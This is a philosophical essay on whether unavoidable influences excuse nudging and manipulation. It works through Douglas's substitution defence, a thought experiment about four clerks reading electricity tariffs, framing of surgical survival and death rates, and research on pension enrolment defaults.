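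### Swapping one influence for another

For similar arguments, the encyclopedia entry cites Thomas Douglas and Massimo Renzo. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, has no subway in his argument. He starts from a close relative of the inevitability argument, which he calls the Mere Substitution Defence:

1. All the influences that an intervention exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would also have been present without it.
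2. An intervention does not wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have applied to those choices anyway.
3. So the intervention does not wrong them.

A lot depends on what counts as a different "kind" of influence. If Jack sets out the food on Tuesday instead of Jill on Wednesday, the influence on customers differs in ways nobody should care about. Douglas therefore counts only morally relevant differences, meaning those that make the new influence more problematic than the one it replaces. He finds two candidates in the cafeteria. The new layout is intentional, whereas the old one may have been accidental. The new layout also probably favours different food, or there would have been no point in changing it. Anyone who thinks typical nudges don't wrong anybody has to say that these differences don't always matter.

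Douglas then describes another case that would pass the same test. A university cafeteria sprays a safe drug into the air that gives people who inhale it a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use it, but the staff do nothing to draw attention to it. Many philosophers would say that this wrongs the customers. But chemicals already influence everyone's choices. For example, how much salt someone has eaten partly determines the level of a hormone in her brain, angiotensin II, which affects how thirsty she is and so whether she buys water or coffee. The spray replaces some chemical influences with others, much as a new layout replaces an old one. The replacement is intentional and favours different food, but the defender of nudging has already said that these differences don't always matter.

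She might reply that the drug is stronger than the influences it replaces. Douglas answers that the staff could lower the dose, and that nudges vary in strength too. If the staff had arranged the shelves to save time on restocking, bottled water might have ended up at eye level, and it would probably not have influenced customers to the same degree as a salad in the same spot.

A better reply is that the drug acts directly on people's bodies rather than through anything they perceive, and so infringes their right to bodily integrity. But philosophers usually derive that right from deeper rights over one's own person, such as a right to autonomy, and critics say that nudges infringe those deeper rights. The defender would have to explain why the spray infringes them and the nudge doesn't, even when people know that cafeterias use the spray, can easily eat elsewhere, and aren't being irrational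 in responding to it. Douglas doesn't rule out such an explanation. He concludes only that if the defence works for typical nudges, it also works for some versions of the spray. The defender can accept those versions as harmless, stop defending some nudges, find the missing difference, or insist on a difference without arguing for it. Douglas thinks each option involves a significant concession.

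I think this damages the substitution defence more than the inevitability argument. The substitution defence depends on what would have influenced the customers anyway. The inevitability argument depends on what the staff can avoid, and they can avoid turning on a sprinkler but not putting something at eye level. In a note, Douglas considers the reply that withholding the spray is also an influence, and points out that by this reasoning the defence would cover any intervention.

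The spray case can test whether inevitability matters if we change it so that the staff can't avoid a chemical influence. Suppose the cafeteria has to disinfect its tables and only two products are on sale. Both give off an odourless vapour, but one makes people slightly keener on vegetables and the other slightly keener on cake. A manager who knows this and buys the first product alters her customers' brain chemistry on purpose, just as the staff with the spray do. Yet it is much harder to say that she wrongs them, and the important difference is that she had to use one vapour or the other. So inevitability does seem to matter morally. But it would not excuse a manager who bought the second product because cake is more profitable, and whose customers then ate more cake than was good for them. She would be misusing a power she couldn't avoid having, as Jones does when he blocks his rival.

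Renzo appeals to the manipulator's aim to explain why background influences are no excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. On this view, a manipulator uses people's capacity to reason rather than switching it off. An accidental layout can't manipulate in this sense, because nobody arranged it to make anyone reason badly, so its existence doesn't excuse a person who does have that aim. Noggle worries that "reasons" in accounts of this type can mean several things, including the reasons a person really has, those she believes she has, and those that concern only her own interests.

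### Four clerks and one telephone call

Suppose an electricity company offers two tariffs, one with a fixed price and one that follows the market. Its clerks have to read both aloud to anyone who calls, so one has to come first, and some callers take whichever they hear first. Mrs Lind, who is one of those callers, has a tight budget and would be better off with the fixed price. Any of four clerks might answer her call, and each would read the fixed tariff first.

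Tom would put the fixed tariff first without thinking about it. Clara would do so because the market tariff is easier to follow once a caller has a fixed price to compare it with. Helen has looked at Mrs Lind's account and seen that the fixed tariff suits her, and she knows that putting it first will give it an advantage. Max also knows about this advantage, but he hasn't looked at the account, and he earns commission on the fixed tariff.

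All four clerks would use the same words in the same tone, and Mrs Lind would choose the fixed tariff each time. They could all truthfully say that one tariff had to come first. So if Max manipulates her and Tom doesn't, the difference must lie in what the clerks have in mind, since she hears the same thing and pays the same amount either way.

T. M. Wilkinson's account of manipulation requires an intention to control someone by manipulative means. Tom and Clara have no such intention, since neither is trying to settle which tariff Mrs Lind takes, but Helen and Max both are. To avoid circularity, the account needs a separate explanation of what makes means manipulative. It could use Joseph Raz's remark, which Noggle quotes, that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Mrs Lind can't learn what a tariff will cost her from its place in a list, so getting her to decide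 by its place fits that description. On that reading, Helen and Max both manipulate her. But Wilkinson thinks manipulative nudges can sometimes be justified, so he could say that Helen manipulates Mrs Lind and is right to do it.

Noggle's account treats manipulation as trickery. In the original 1996 version, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure, such as nagging, by counting it as a mistake to give in against one's better judgement.

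On this account, Tom and Clara aren't manipulating anyone, because neither is trying to produce a mistake. Max is trying to get Mrs Lind to give weight to something that deserves none. Helen does the same, but she draws attention to the tariff that deserves it, so her case depends on whether reaching the right answer for a bad reason is a mistake. Philosophers who favour the trickery account could disagree about her. Anne Barnhill, for example, adds that the influence must typically work against the target's interests, or be likely to do so in the circumstances. By that standard, Helen probably isn't manipulating anyone.

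Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that the trickery account looks for the wrong intention. A cafeteria manager who positions healthy food to promote it intends students to eat it, and at most accepts bad reasoning as a side effect. This objection seems wrong about Max. The order can earn him a commission only if a caller gives it more weight than it deserves, so her mistake is his means of getting paid. He would be just as happy if she chose the fixed tariff on its merits, but he can still intend her mistake, just as a burglar who would have been happy to find the door open still breaks the window on purpose.

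Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Taken literally, this covers all four clerks, because Mrs Lind doesn't know that the order affects her, whichever clerk is reading. But they also write of "imposing" a hidden influence. If imposing an influence requires meaning to influence someone, the definition covers the clerks Helen and Max but not Tom and Clara.

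Both could then avoid the charge by telling callers that people tend to favour the tariff they hear first. Some callers would still favour it, and Max would still collect his commission from them. Noggle objects to the account because people can usually tell when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, yet such tactics still seem manipulative. Noggle adds that if redrawing electoral districts for advantage is manipulative at all, it is still manipulative when a party does it openly.

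Gregory Whitfield focuses on hidden intentions rather than hidden influence. On his definition, manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what they intend. Because Max has to put one tariff first, the order doesn't reveal his intention. If Mrs Lind accuses him of steering her, he can truthfully reply that one tariff had to come first. He would find it harder to explain away a false claim about prices. The fact that some order is unavoidable therefore helps Max hide what he intends, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it as a defence.

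On Klenk's positive account, manipulators are negligent because they don't choose their method to reveal reasons to the other person. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) describes manipulation in its subtitle as "sometimes hidden, always careless". On this account, Clara deserves credit for choosing the order to help Mrs Lind understand what was on offer, while on the other accounts she is at best not at fault. Helen and Max both manipulate on Klenk's account, since each chose the order for its pull. Klenk would probably accept this about Helen, since he considers the cafeteria manager arguably manipulative despite the manager's good aim.

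Tom is harder to classify. He had no reason for choosing the order, so he didn't choose it for its power to reveal reasons either. On Klenk's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a manipulator wants someone to do something and disregards whether his method reveals reasons to do it. Tom has no preference about which tariff Mrs Lind takes, so on this view he doesn't manipulate her. If manipulation didn't require such a preference, much careless talk would count as manipulation.

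| Clerk | Reason for the order | Intention to control | Trickery | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom | None | No | No | Only if intention isn't needed | No, since he has no wish about the choice |
| Clara | Clarity | No | No | Only if intention isn't needed | No |
| Helen | To help Mrs Lind, by using the order bias | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Max | To earn commission, by using the order bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

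Since all four clerks had to put something first, the inevitability argument can't explain why Max is in a worse position than Clara. It does help defend Tom and Clara against a critic who counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, because that critic would have to say that nobody can read out a list without manipulating the listener. But few critics make this objection to all influence.

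A "yes" in the table also doesn't show that a clerk does wrong. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Noggle reports that Cohen also treats manipulation as a matter of degree. On this view, an influence comes closer to the clearest cases if it plays on people's vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or has effects they don't want. Both clerks play on a vulnerability without saying so, but Max is also willing to sell callers a tariff that doesn't suit them, so over a week of calls he will probably come closer to the clearest cases than Helen.

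Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation, and whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is more useful here than trying to settle whether Helen "really" manipulates Mrs Lind. The objection to Max is that he uses Mrs Lind's decision to make money for himself, without caring whether she loses by it. He resembles the Jones who blocks his rival, although Mrs Lind happens to lose nothing. Helen resembles the Jones who keeps a stranger from getting off at the wrong stop, except that Jones couldn't make himself heard and Helen is on the telephone. She decided what suits Mrs Lind and acted on it without telling her. That is a real complaint, but a much smaller one than the objection to Max, and Helen could meet it by telling Mrs Lind in one sentence what she is doing.

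### What it means to exploit a bias

Critics often say that nudges exploit people's biases. "Exploit" can mean "make use of", as when an engineer exploits a waterfall to generate power, or "take unfair advantage of", as when a landlord exploits a tenant's ignorance of the law. Helen certainly makes use of a bias, but calling this exploitation makes it easy to assume, without argument, that she also takes unfair advantage of Mrs Lind.

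The philosopher Valerie Joly Chock distinguishes nudges that counteract an existing bias from nudges that don't. If Helen's callers are already biased toward the wrong tariff, she can say that the order only corrects their bias. Suppose that the market tariff comes with three free months, and that callers tend to overvalue them. Of 100 callers, 60 would choose the fixed tariff if they worked out the costs, and 40 would choose the market tariff. When clerks read the market tariff first, the free months lead 15 of the 60 to choose it, so only 45 callers take the fixed tariff. When clerks read the fixed tariff first, 15 callers switch to it, and the total rises to 60.

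The totals are now what they would have been if everyone had done the sums, but some callers may still have the wrong tariff. The 15 who switch may be the ones who would have fallen for the free months, or they may be callers who were right to prefer the market tariff and now take the fixed price because they heard it first.

| Order | Take the fixed tariff | Take the market tariff | Callers with the wrong tariff |
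| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market tariff first | 45 | 55 | 15 |
| Fixed tariff first, and the misled callers switch | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed tariff first, and other callers switch | 60 | 40 | 30 |

In the last row, the order cancels the bias on average but doubles the number of people with the wrong tariff. No one could see this from company records that showed only the totals. So a nudge counteracts a bias, in the sense that matters to the person choosing, only if it works on the people who have the bias. Helen can see the caller's account, so she is much better placed to ensure this than a manager who writes one script for everyone.

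When one bias cancels another in the same person, it seems wrong to call this exploitation in the sense of taking unfair advantage. The caller ends up with the tariff she would have chosen if she had done the sums, and nobody has gained at her expense. But she still hasn't understood why the fixed tariff is better, and may fall for the next offer of free months. If Helen can tell her that the free months save £45 and the fixed price saves £90 over the year, Helen can remove the mistake instead of setting another one against it. On Klenk's account, this would be better because it would give the caller a reason. The case for counteracting a bias is strongest when the clerk has tried to explain and failed, or when there is no time to explain.

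A nudge that doesn't counteract a bias needs a different defence. Suppose a caller has valued the free months correctly and has no other bias in favour of the market tariff, but can still be swayed by the order of the tariffs. One tariff still has to come first. Helen can't say that she is undoing an earlier distortion, so she has to rely on her view of what suits the caller. The caller loses nothing if that view is right, but if it is wrong, Helen has worsened a decision that the caller might have got right without her. The same goes for Max, who doesn't even have a view about what suits the caller.

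Some defenders of nudging say that nudges need not exploit anything irrational. *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (Douglas, 2022) discusses two of them. Andreas Schmidt denies that nudges harness irrational processes or subvert people's rationality, and Neil Levy holds that nudges do give reasons.

The order of the tariffs shows how such a view could work. Callers may assume that clerks start with the tariff they would recommend, and it is often sensible to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more. If so, Helen gives Mrs Lind a good hint. Max's hint happens to be right, but he pretends to have made a judgement when he hasn't. He would then be open to a charge of deception, while the charge against Helen would largely disappear. This depends on what callers assume, however, and some may follow the order without taking it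 as a hint. Douglas argues that if Schmidt's and Levy's defences succeed, they also extend to some interventions in people's brains without their consent, which challenges anyone who accepts the nudge but rejects the spray.

Even a caller who reasons well can serve someone else's purposes. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that nudging can be compatible with good reasoning, and worries that designers can therefore rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Klenk gives an example that involves no nudge. A politician who cares nothing for the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, although they were right to accept her arguments.

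That verdict is hard to accept without reservation. Suppose Max tossed a coin to decide the order, then gave Mrs Lind accurate figures showing that the fixed tariff would suit her, but did so only because he wanted the commission. Many people would call that honest selling. He would not be exploiting a bias, and she would have the information she needed to decide for herself. She might still want to know about the commission before deciding how far to trust his figures.

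## The surgeon who must state a survival rate or a death rate

The clerks could choose only which tariff to read first, but a surgeon also has to choose her words. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients die during a certain lung operation, and a man considering it asks how dangerous it is. His surgeon can tell him that 90 per cent of patients survive or that 10 per cent die. She can't stay silent, because he has asked and because his consent would mean little if he didn't know the risk. This case suits the inevitability argument better than any other.

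A surgeon could toss a coin before each appointment to decide whether to state a survival rate or a death rate. Ivanković and Moles say it is hard to imagine a doctor picking the frame at random once a patient has sought their help, but researchers do this to volunteers when they test framing. As with the cafeteria manager's coin toss, though, the choice would still influence people.

### How much the wording matters

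In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. Surgery carried a risk of immediate death, but more patients were alive after five years with surgery than with radiation.

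| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| Dead by the end of treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead by one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead by five years | 66 | 78 |
| The three death figures added together (a mistake) | 108 | 101 |

Overall, 75 per cent chose surgery when they read about survivors, and 58 per cent when they read about deaths. If nobody would choose surgery only after reading about deaths, then of every 100 people, 58 would choose surgery under either wording, 25 would choose radiation under either wording, and 17 would choose surgery only after reading about survivors. These 17 correspond to the forty students who take whatever food comes first.

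The effect appeared in all three groups, including the physicians. This is a problem for a surgeon who wants to use the survival rate to steer patients towards the better treatment, because her own view of which is better may depend on how the figures were worded when she first read them.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger gap. Surgery was chosen by 81.3 per cent of those who read about survivors and 20.0 per cent of those who read about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics were as susceptible as the rest. But many of those who read about deaths had misunderstood the figures, adding the 10 deaths during treatment to the 32 deaths by one year, which already included them. One complained that surgery seemed to kill 108 people out of 100. Adding the figures this way also makes surgery look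 deadlier than radiation, although it is safer over five years.

Macchi and Zulato then changed the wording so that readers could add up the figures correctly. They told a new group that 10 people would die during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. In this group, 71.1 per cent chose surgery, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent among students who read about survivors. With the old wording, in the same experiment, 22.2 per cent chose surgery after reading about deaths and 64.4 per cent after reading about survivors. In a third experiment, with 430 people who all read about deaths, 51.8 per cent of those who saw the old wording thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4 per cent of those who saw the new one.

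Misreading therefore seems to explain most of the gap in Milan, but it may not explain all framing effects in medicine. Only 45 students read each version in the second experiment, so its 2-point gap is compatible with a true gap as large as McNeil's 17 points. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, found a framing effect even when they counted the deaths in each period separately, so that readers could not go wrong by adding them up. In all these experiments, people were imagining a cancer they didn't have.

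Still, the result changes the surgeon's position, which is usually described as a choice between two ways of giving the same facts, either of which will sway some patients. If half of her patients misread one version, she has a good reason to avoid it that has nothing to do with getting consent. She can also keep the death figures and remove much of their influence by adding the word "more".

A single figure might mislead people too. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* discusses experiments by David Mandel in which people chose between two public programmes against an epidemic. When Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood a statement such as "400 die", 64 per cent said they took it to mean at least 400, and 30 per cent exactly 400. A patient who hears that 10 in 100 die may likewise think the true death rate could be higher, while one who hears that 90 survive may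 think it could be lower. In another of Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when "exactly" came before the numbers.

Yeo admits that other researchers failed to replicate this last result, and that Mandel's subjects may have reported whichever reading made their earlier choices look sensible. But Yeo thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough, because the surgeon can guard against the problem by saying "exactly" or giving both figures. That seems right when the precaution adds only a word or two.

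### Cohen's and Brooks's defence

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen defends the surgeon in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013). He concedes that a nudge can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses, but argues that nudging is legitimate in many other cases. One of his arguments, which Scott Gelfand sets out in *The Meta-Nudge* (2016), is that a surgeon sometimes can't avoid nudging a patient either towards an operation or away from it, and does nothing wrong by nudging him towards it if she believes it is his best option. Gelfand writes in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* (2022) that Cohen thinks she has a duty to do so, since nudging him the other way would harm him.

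The claim about duty has some force. Gelfand describes a doctor whose patient will stop listening as soon as he hears of a treatment that sounds good enough. If she knows this and starts with a treatment she thinks is inferior, she has served him badly, and she can't excuse herself by saying she left the order to chance. But this shows only that putting the better treatment first is better than putting it last. It might be better still to tell him at the start that there are five treatments and that he should hear about all of them.

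In *Should we nudge informed consent?*, Brooks (2013) thinks that Cohen is too cautious. He holds that nudges are defensible and also inescapable, because people always choose within some context, so doctors should ask how best to nudge rather than whether to. On this reasoning, as with Sunstein's moonlight, everything that influences a choice is a nudge, so we learn little about a surgeon who picks a sentence for its effect. Cohen's version is better because it concerns what the surgeon knows. She has only two sentences to choose from and decades of research on both, so she easily meets the prediction condition.

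Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), replies to Cohen by comparing framing effects with ignorance. Somebody can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists get hurt, and a shop may say that 90 per cent of its customers are satisfied without mentioning the other 10. Medicine has stricter standards because more is at stake and patients can't easily find and judge the facts for themselves. Chwang argues that both reasons apply equally to framing, and that a patient who would refuse the operation if the same risk were worded differently isn't deciding autonomously, any more than a patient who doesn't know the risk.

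Chwang also points out that no doctor can remove all of a patient's ignorance. A doctor doesn't have time to teach him the chemistry of two drugs, for example, so she has to leave something out. But no one would accept this as an excuse for choosing omissions that will get him to sign. She should leave out whatever matters least to his decision. If the comparison holds, the surgeon's reasons for choosing a wording are also open to criticism, even though she has to choose one.

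*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (Director 2023) takes the opposite view to Chwang. As Yeo reports, Director argues that a frame can't deceive anyone, because frames are by definition different ways of giving the same information. Yeo answers that a definition can't settle what patients take a sentence to mean. The students who counted 108 deaths are evidence for Yeo's view, since the two versions were equivalent on paper but conveyed different things to them.

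### Giving both rates

The obvious remedy is to give the patient both rates, saying that 90 per cent survive and 10 per cent die. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports an experiment in which people who saw both rates, and people who saw only survival rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. Adding a survival rate therefore makes a difference to people who would otherwise hear only a death rate, but there is less evidence that adding a death rate makes a difference to people who would otherwise hear only a survival rate.

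This could mean that people who saw both rates understood the figures properly, and that only those who saw the death rates alone were misled. Or it could mean that hearing the word "survival" at all makes some people too hopeful. Chwang raises the second possibility as an objection to giving both rates. He also suggests that patients may hold on to whichever figure they hear first, so "90 per cent survive, 10 per cent die" and "10 per cent die, 90 per cent survive" would be two different frames. A pie chart wouldn't necessarily help either, since a patient might pay more attention to the red slice than the blue one.

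Chwang offers these only as possibilities. Yeo cites Peters and Levin's *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008) to counter the worry about order. But that study used five versions of a problem about an epidemic, so its subjects were judging public programmes rather than a treatment for themselves.

Even if Chwang is right that no wording is neutral, the surgeon can still choose how much influence to have. Suppose the order of the two figures sways 3 patients in 100, while the choice of which figure to give alone sways 17. A surgeon who gives only the survival rate because she wants consent can't say that she had to sway all 17, since she could have given both figures and swayed only 3. She is more like the Jones who shoved his rival in the crowded subway car than the Jones who had to stand in somebody's way.

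Chwang's own solution is that a patient's consent is free of a framing effect if he would still have consented under any other wording, so no neutral wording is needed. Whether he would have depends on his state when he decides, as well as on the sentence he hears. A surgeon can't avoid choosing a wording, but she may be able to help her patient reach a decision that the wording doesn't affect.

### Asking for reasons, or giving a warning

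Gregory Mitchell claims that asking people for their reasons can weaken a framing effect, citing experiments by Miller and Fagley (1991) and by Sieck and Yates (1997). Almashat and colleagues tested a similar method on medical decisions. They gave 102 undergraduates three stories about choosing a treatment and asked some of the students to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Among students who made no lists, the wording affected choices in two of the three stories. It did not affect choices in either of those two stories among students who made lists.

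The groups were small, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. The timing of the question probably matters too. In their first experiment, Macchi and Zulato asked the students to explain their choices only after they had made them, and the wording still made a difference of 61 points. Someone who has already decided is likely to defend his decision. The surgeon should therefore ask her patient what he sees for and against each treatment before asking which one he wants. From his answers, she could also learn whether he had added up the deaths wrongly.

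The surgeon could also warn her patient about the frame, which Gelfand calls a "meta-nudge". She tells him that people who think about success rates are more likely to consent than people who think about failure rates, and she may give him both rates. Gelfand aims to return the patient to the decision he would have made without the nudge. McNeil and colleagues had already suggested in 1982 that bias could be reduced if doctors and patients knew about these effects.

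Nobody seems to have measured how well the warning works. Gelfand knew of no studies, and he says the warning might do nothing or even make patients less likely to consent than they would have been without the nudge. His hope comes from an experiment by Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues, who influenced people's attitudes to risk with subtle cues and found that drawing attention to the cues could cancel their effect, and sometimes more than cancel it. Overcorrection would be serious here, because a man who wanted the operation for good reasons might turn it down after his surgeon had taught him to distrust an accurate figure.

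Chwang wants doctors to explain framing effects thoroughly, and cites a study in which just telling people to think like a scientist made the effects smaller. He accepts that some other biases persist after people learn about them. On present evidence, a surgeon with ten spare minutes would do better to spend them on the list of advantages and disadvantages than on explaining framing effects.

Gelfand accepts that a nudge is permissible if the surgeon can't avoid it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He gives the example of her clothing. She has to wear something, and scrubs might make patients more willing to have surgery, though he notes that nobody has verified this. But if a warning would cancel the effect of her scrubs, she could avoid influencing her patient even though she has to get dressed. How much the inevitability argument excuses therefore depends on how well such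 remedies work, which is an empirical question.

### Can one patient pay enough attention?

Ivanković and Moles object to remedies of this kind because attention runs out, as it did for Jeff, the student who stopped reading the cafeteria's posters. This objection is convincing about lunch, but much less so about an operation that may kill the patient. Ivanković and Moles themselves say that people direct their attention where they see fit and that some decisions are weightier than others. Ignoring the layout of the cafeteria leaves a man more attention for decisions like this one. The surgeon can also help her patient by handing him a sheet of paper with two columns and waiting while he fills it in, whereas Jeff had to notice the posters by himself every day.

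Their answer would be stronger if it appealed to the patient's condition. He may be frightened, in pain or exhausted, and Gelfand observes that listing advantages and disadvantages takes time and that patients under stress may not want to do it. The evidence that listing works comes from undergraduates who weren't ill. In an emergency there may be no time for it. The surgeon then has to say something quickly, and the inevitability argument applies to nearly all of the effect her wording has on him.

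The surgeon also uses more than one frame in a consultation. McNeil and colleagues found that more people chose surgery when they knew which treatment was which, and when the figures gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at a given time. Her tone and the order of the treatments may matter too. The patient can't work through all of these, but Chwang asks only that doctors deal with the most important framing effects, just as they explain the most important risks. The patient's limited attention therefore excuses the surgeon for the influences that remain after she deals with the large ones, but not for leaving a large one that she knew how to reduce.

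### Two surgeons and one sentence

Dr Novak and Dr Ames each tell Mr Hale, who has cancer, "Of 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive it." Dr Novak chooses this wording because her patients understand survival figures best, while Dr Ames chooses it because it gets more of her patients to sign the consent form. Both surgeons think the operation is right for Mr Hale and tell him about the recovery and the alternatives.

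Stating a survival rate is not wrong in itself. Simkulet argues in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit* that nudging is incompatible with informed consent, which makes him one of the harshest critics of doctors who nudge. Yet Gelfand reports that even Simkulet doesn't think a doctor who gives the success rate is necessarily nudging, because knowing that rate can help a patient choose rationally.

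Mr Hale could complain that Dr Ames chose what to tell him according to what it would make him do. If death rates had got more signatures, she would have given him a death rate, even if he would have understood it less well. Pointing out that she had to use some wording doesn't answer him, because he isn't objecting to that. She can reply that she had his interests at heart, like Helen, the clerk who put the right tariff first for Mrs Lind. But the complaint is more serious here than in Helen's telephone call, because consent is meant partly to give the patient a check on the surgeon's opinion. If she uses her opinion to decide which words will get his agreement, she weakens that check when he most needs it.

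Parmer describes a surgeon who has a better excuse than Dr Ames. Her patient has a growth in his throat, and after the operation he will need a feeding tube for a long time. She suspects that he will give too much weight to the tube and the painful recovery, so she considers telling him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still has it. She would be trying to correct a mistake. But he may hate the idea of the tube more than she would, which isn't a mistake, and the frame will influence him either way. She could find out by asking him. Yeo notes that a doctor may also argue openly for the treatment she thinks best, and that this may work as well as framing.

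Mr Hale has much less reason to complain about Dr Novak. He might object that she gave him only the survival rate, but she could fix this by adding that 10 in 100 die. She may know that her sentence also makes patients more likely to consent, and may even be glad of it. But unlike Dr Ames, she would change the sentence if she learned that patients understood another one better, even if fewer of them then consented. Many real surgeons probably want both understanding and consent, and have never had to find out which motive is stronger.

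Mr Hale couldn't tell from a recording of the conversation which surgeon he had. Checking that she described both treatments in the same way wouldn't help either, because in McNeil's study, people who read survival rates for both surgery and radiation were more likely to choose surgery than people who read death rates for both. Recordings of the surgeon with patients for whom she recommends radiation would be more useful. Dr Ames would have a reason to switch to death rates with those patients, while Dr Novak would go on talking about survivors. But if Dr Ames recommends surgery to everyone, she never has a reason to switch, and Mr Hale couldn't distinguish her recordings from Dr Novak's.

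Their hospital could instead ask both surgeons to give both rates and to have patients write down the advantages and disadvantages before deciding. This would take either surgeon a few minutes with each patient. Dr Ames would probably also get fewer signatures, so she would have more reason to resist, though a surgeon who objects may just be short of time. If the hospital insisted, Mr Hale would have much the same protection with either surgeon, and he could decide without knowing which of the two he had.

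## Pension enrolment and ballot order: can a designer avoid steering?

An employer can't both enrol a new employee in the pension plan and leave her out of it, the way a surgeon can give a patient both rates. If the employee never fills in a form, she will either be enrolled or not. Defenders of nudging often cite pension defaults because having a default seems unavoidable for an employer. Economists have studied what happens when an employer more or less does without one.

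### What a pension default does

Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that takes a share of each pay cheque, often with a contribution from the employer. Employees join an opt-in plan by signing up, while under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up and they can leave. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that switched from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Among employees who had to sign up, 49 per cent took part, compared with 86 per cent of new employees who were enrolled automatically. If both groups had similar preferences, then for at least 37 of every 100 employees, saving for retirement depended on what happened if they did nothing.

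The default also affected how people saved. Many of the new employees kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, put the share who initially keep both at about three-quarters. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Employees who take it as advice have a reason to keep it, and a good one if the company chose the rate with care, but those who mean to save more and keep putting it off have no such reason.

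Staying at a low default contribution rate can reduce employees' savings. In a passage quoted by Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea mention simulations in which automatic enrolment may leave employees with lower total savings after only a few years than a plan they have to join themselves. A graph in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows participation in an opt-in plan rising from about 25 per cent in the first month to 80 per cent by the twentieth. For a rough calculation, assume that all employees earn the same, that those who join an opt-in plan save 6 per cent of pay, and that an automatic plan starts everyone at 3 per cent and nobody changes anything. In the first month, the opt-in plan collects 1.5 per cent of all pay and the automatic plan collects 3 per cent.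 By the twentieth month, the opt-in plan collects 4.8 per cent, while the automatic plan still collects 3 per cent because employees who would have signed up for 6 per cent have stayed at the default.

An employer can try to correct this with automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate each year unless the employee objects. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine plans and accounted for what employees do after enrolment. People change jobs, often before they have full rights to the employer's contributions, and withdraw a large share of their savings when they leave. Only 40 per cent of those who had escalation as a default let their rate rise on the first scheduled date. The paper estimates that, in the long run, automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6 per cent of income and automatic escalation by another 0.3 per cent. The Center for Retirement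 Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that, at firms that adopted both policies at once, removing optimistic assumptions cut the estimated gain from 3.5 per cent of income to 0.8 per cent.

These figures complicate the prediction condition. An employer who introduces automatic enrolment can predict very well how many people will be in the plan after three months. She may be much less able to predict how much they will have saved after ten years, though those savings were her reason for enrolling them. Ivanković and Moles would probably say that she controls the enrolment and is responsible for it. But her claim that the default makes people better off relies on a prediction that specialists were still revising downwards in 2024.

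### Asking every employee

Koralus sets out three arrangements for a pension plan. The employer can enrol people and let them opt out, leave them out and let them opt in, or require them to choose before they can continue. The last, active choice, has no default. If it is available, the employer does not have to set a default, but she still has to choose the wording of the question and the order of the answers.

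Carroll and colleagues found a large financial firm that had unintentionally used something close to active choice. Until November 1997, it gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department followed up with people who forgot it. Then the firm replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call to join. It made the change for convenience, and nobody there expected it to affect saving.

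The economists compared 2,231 employees who joined the firm between January and July 1997, and so had to fill in the form, with 2,349 who joined in the same months of 1998 and had the telephone number. After three months, 69 per cent of the 1997 group were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of the 1998 group. The gap was still 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The 1998 group took thirty months to reach 69 per cent.

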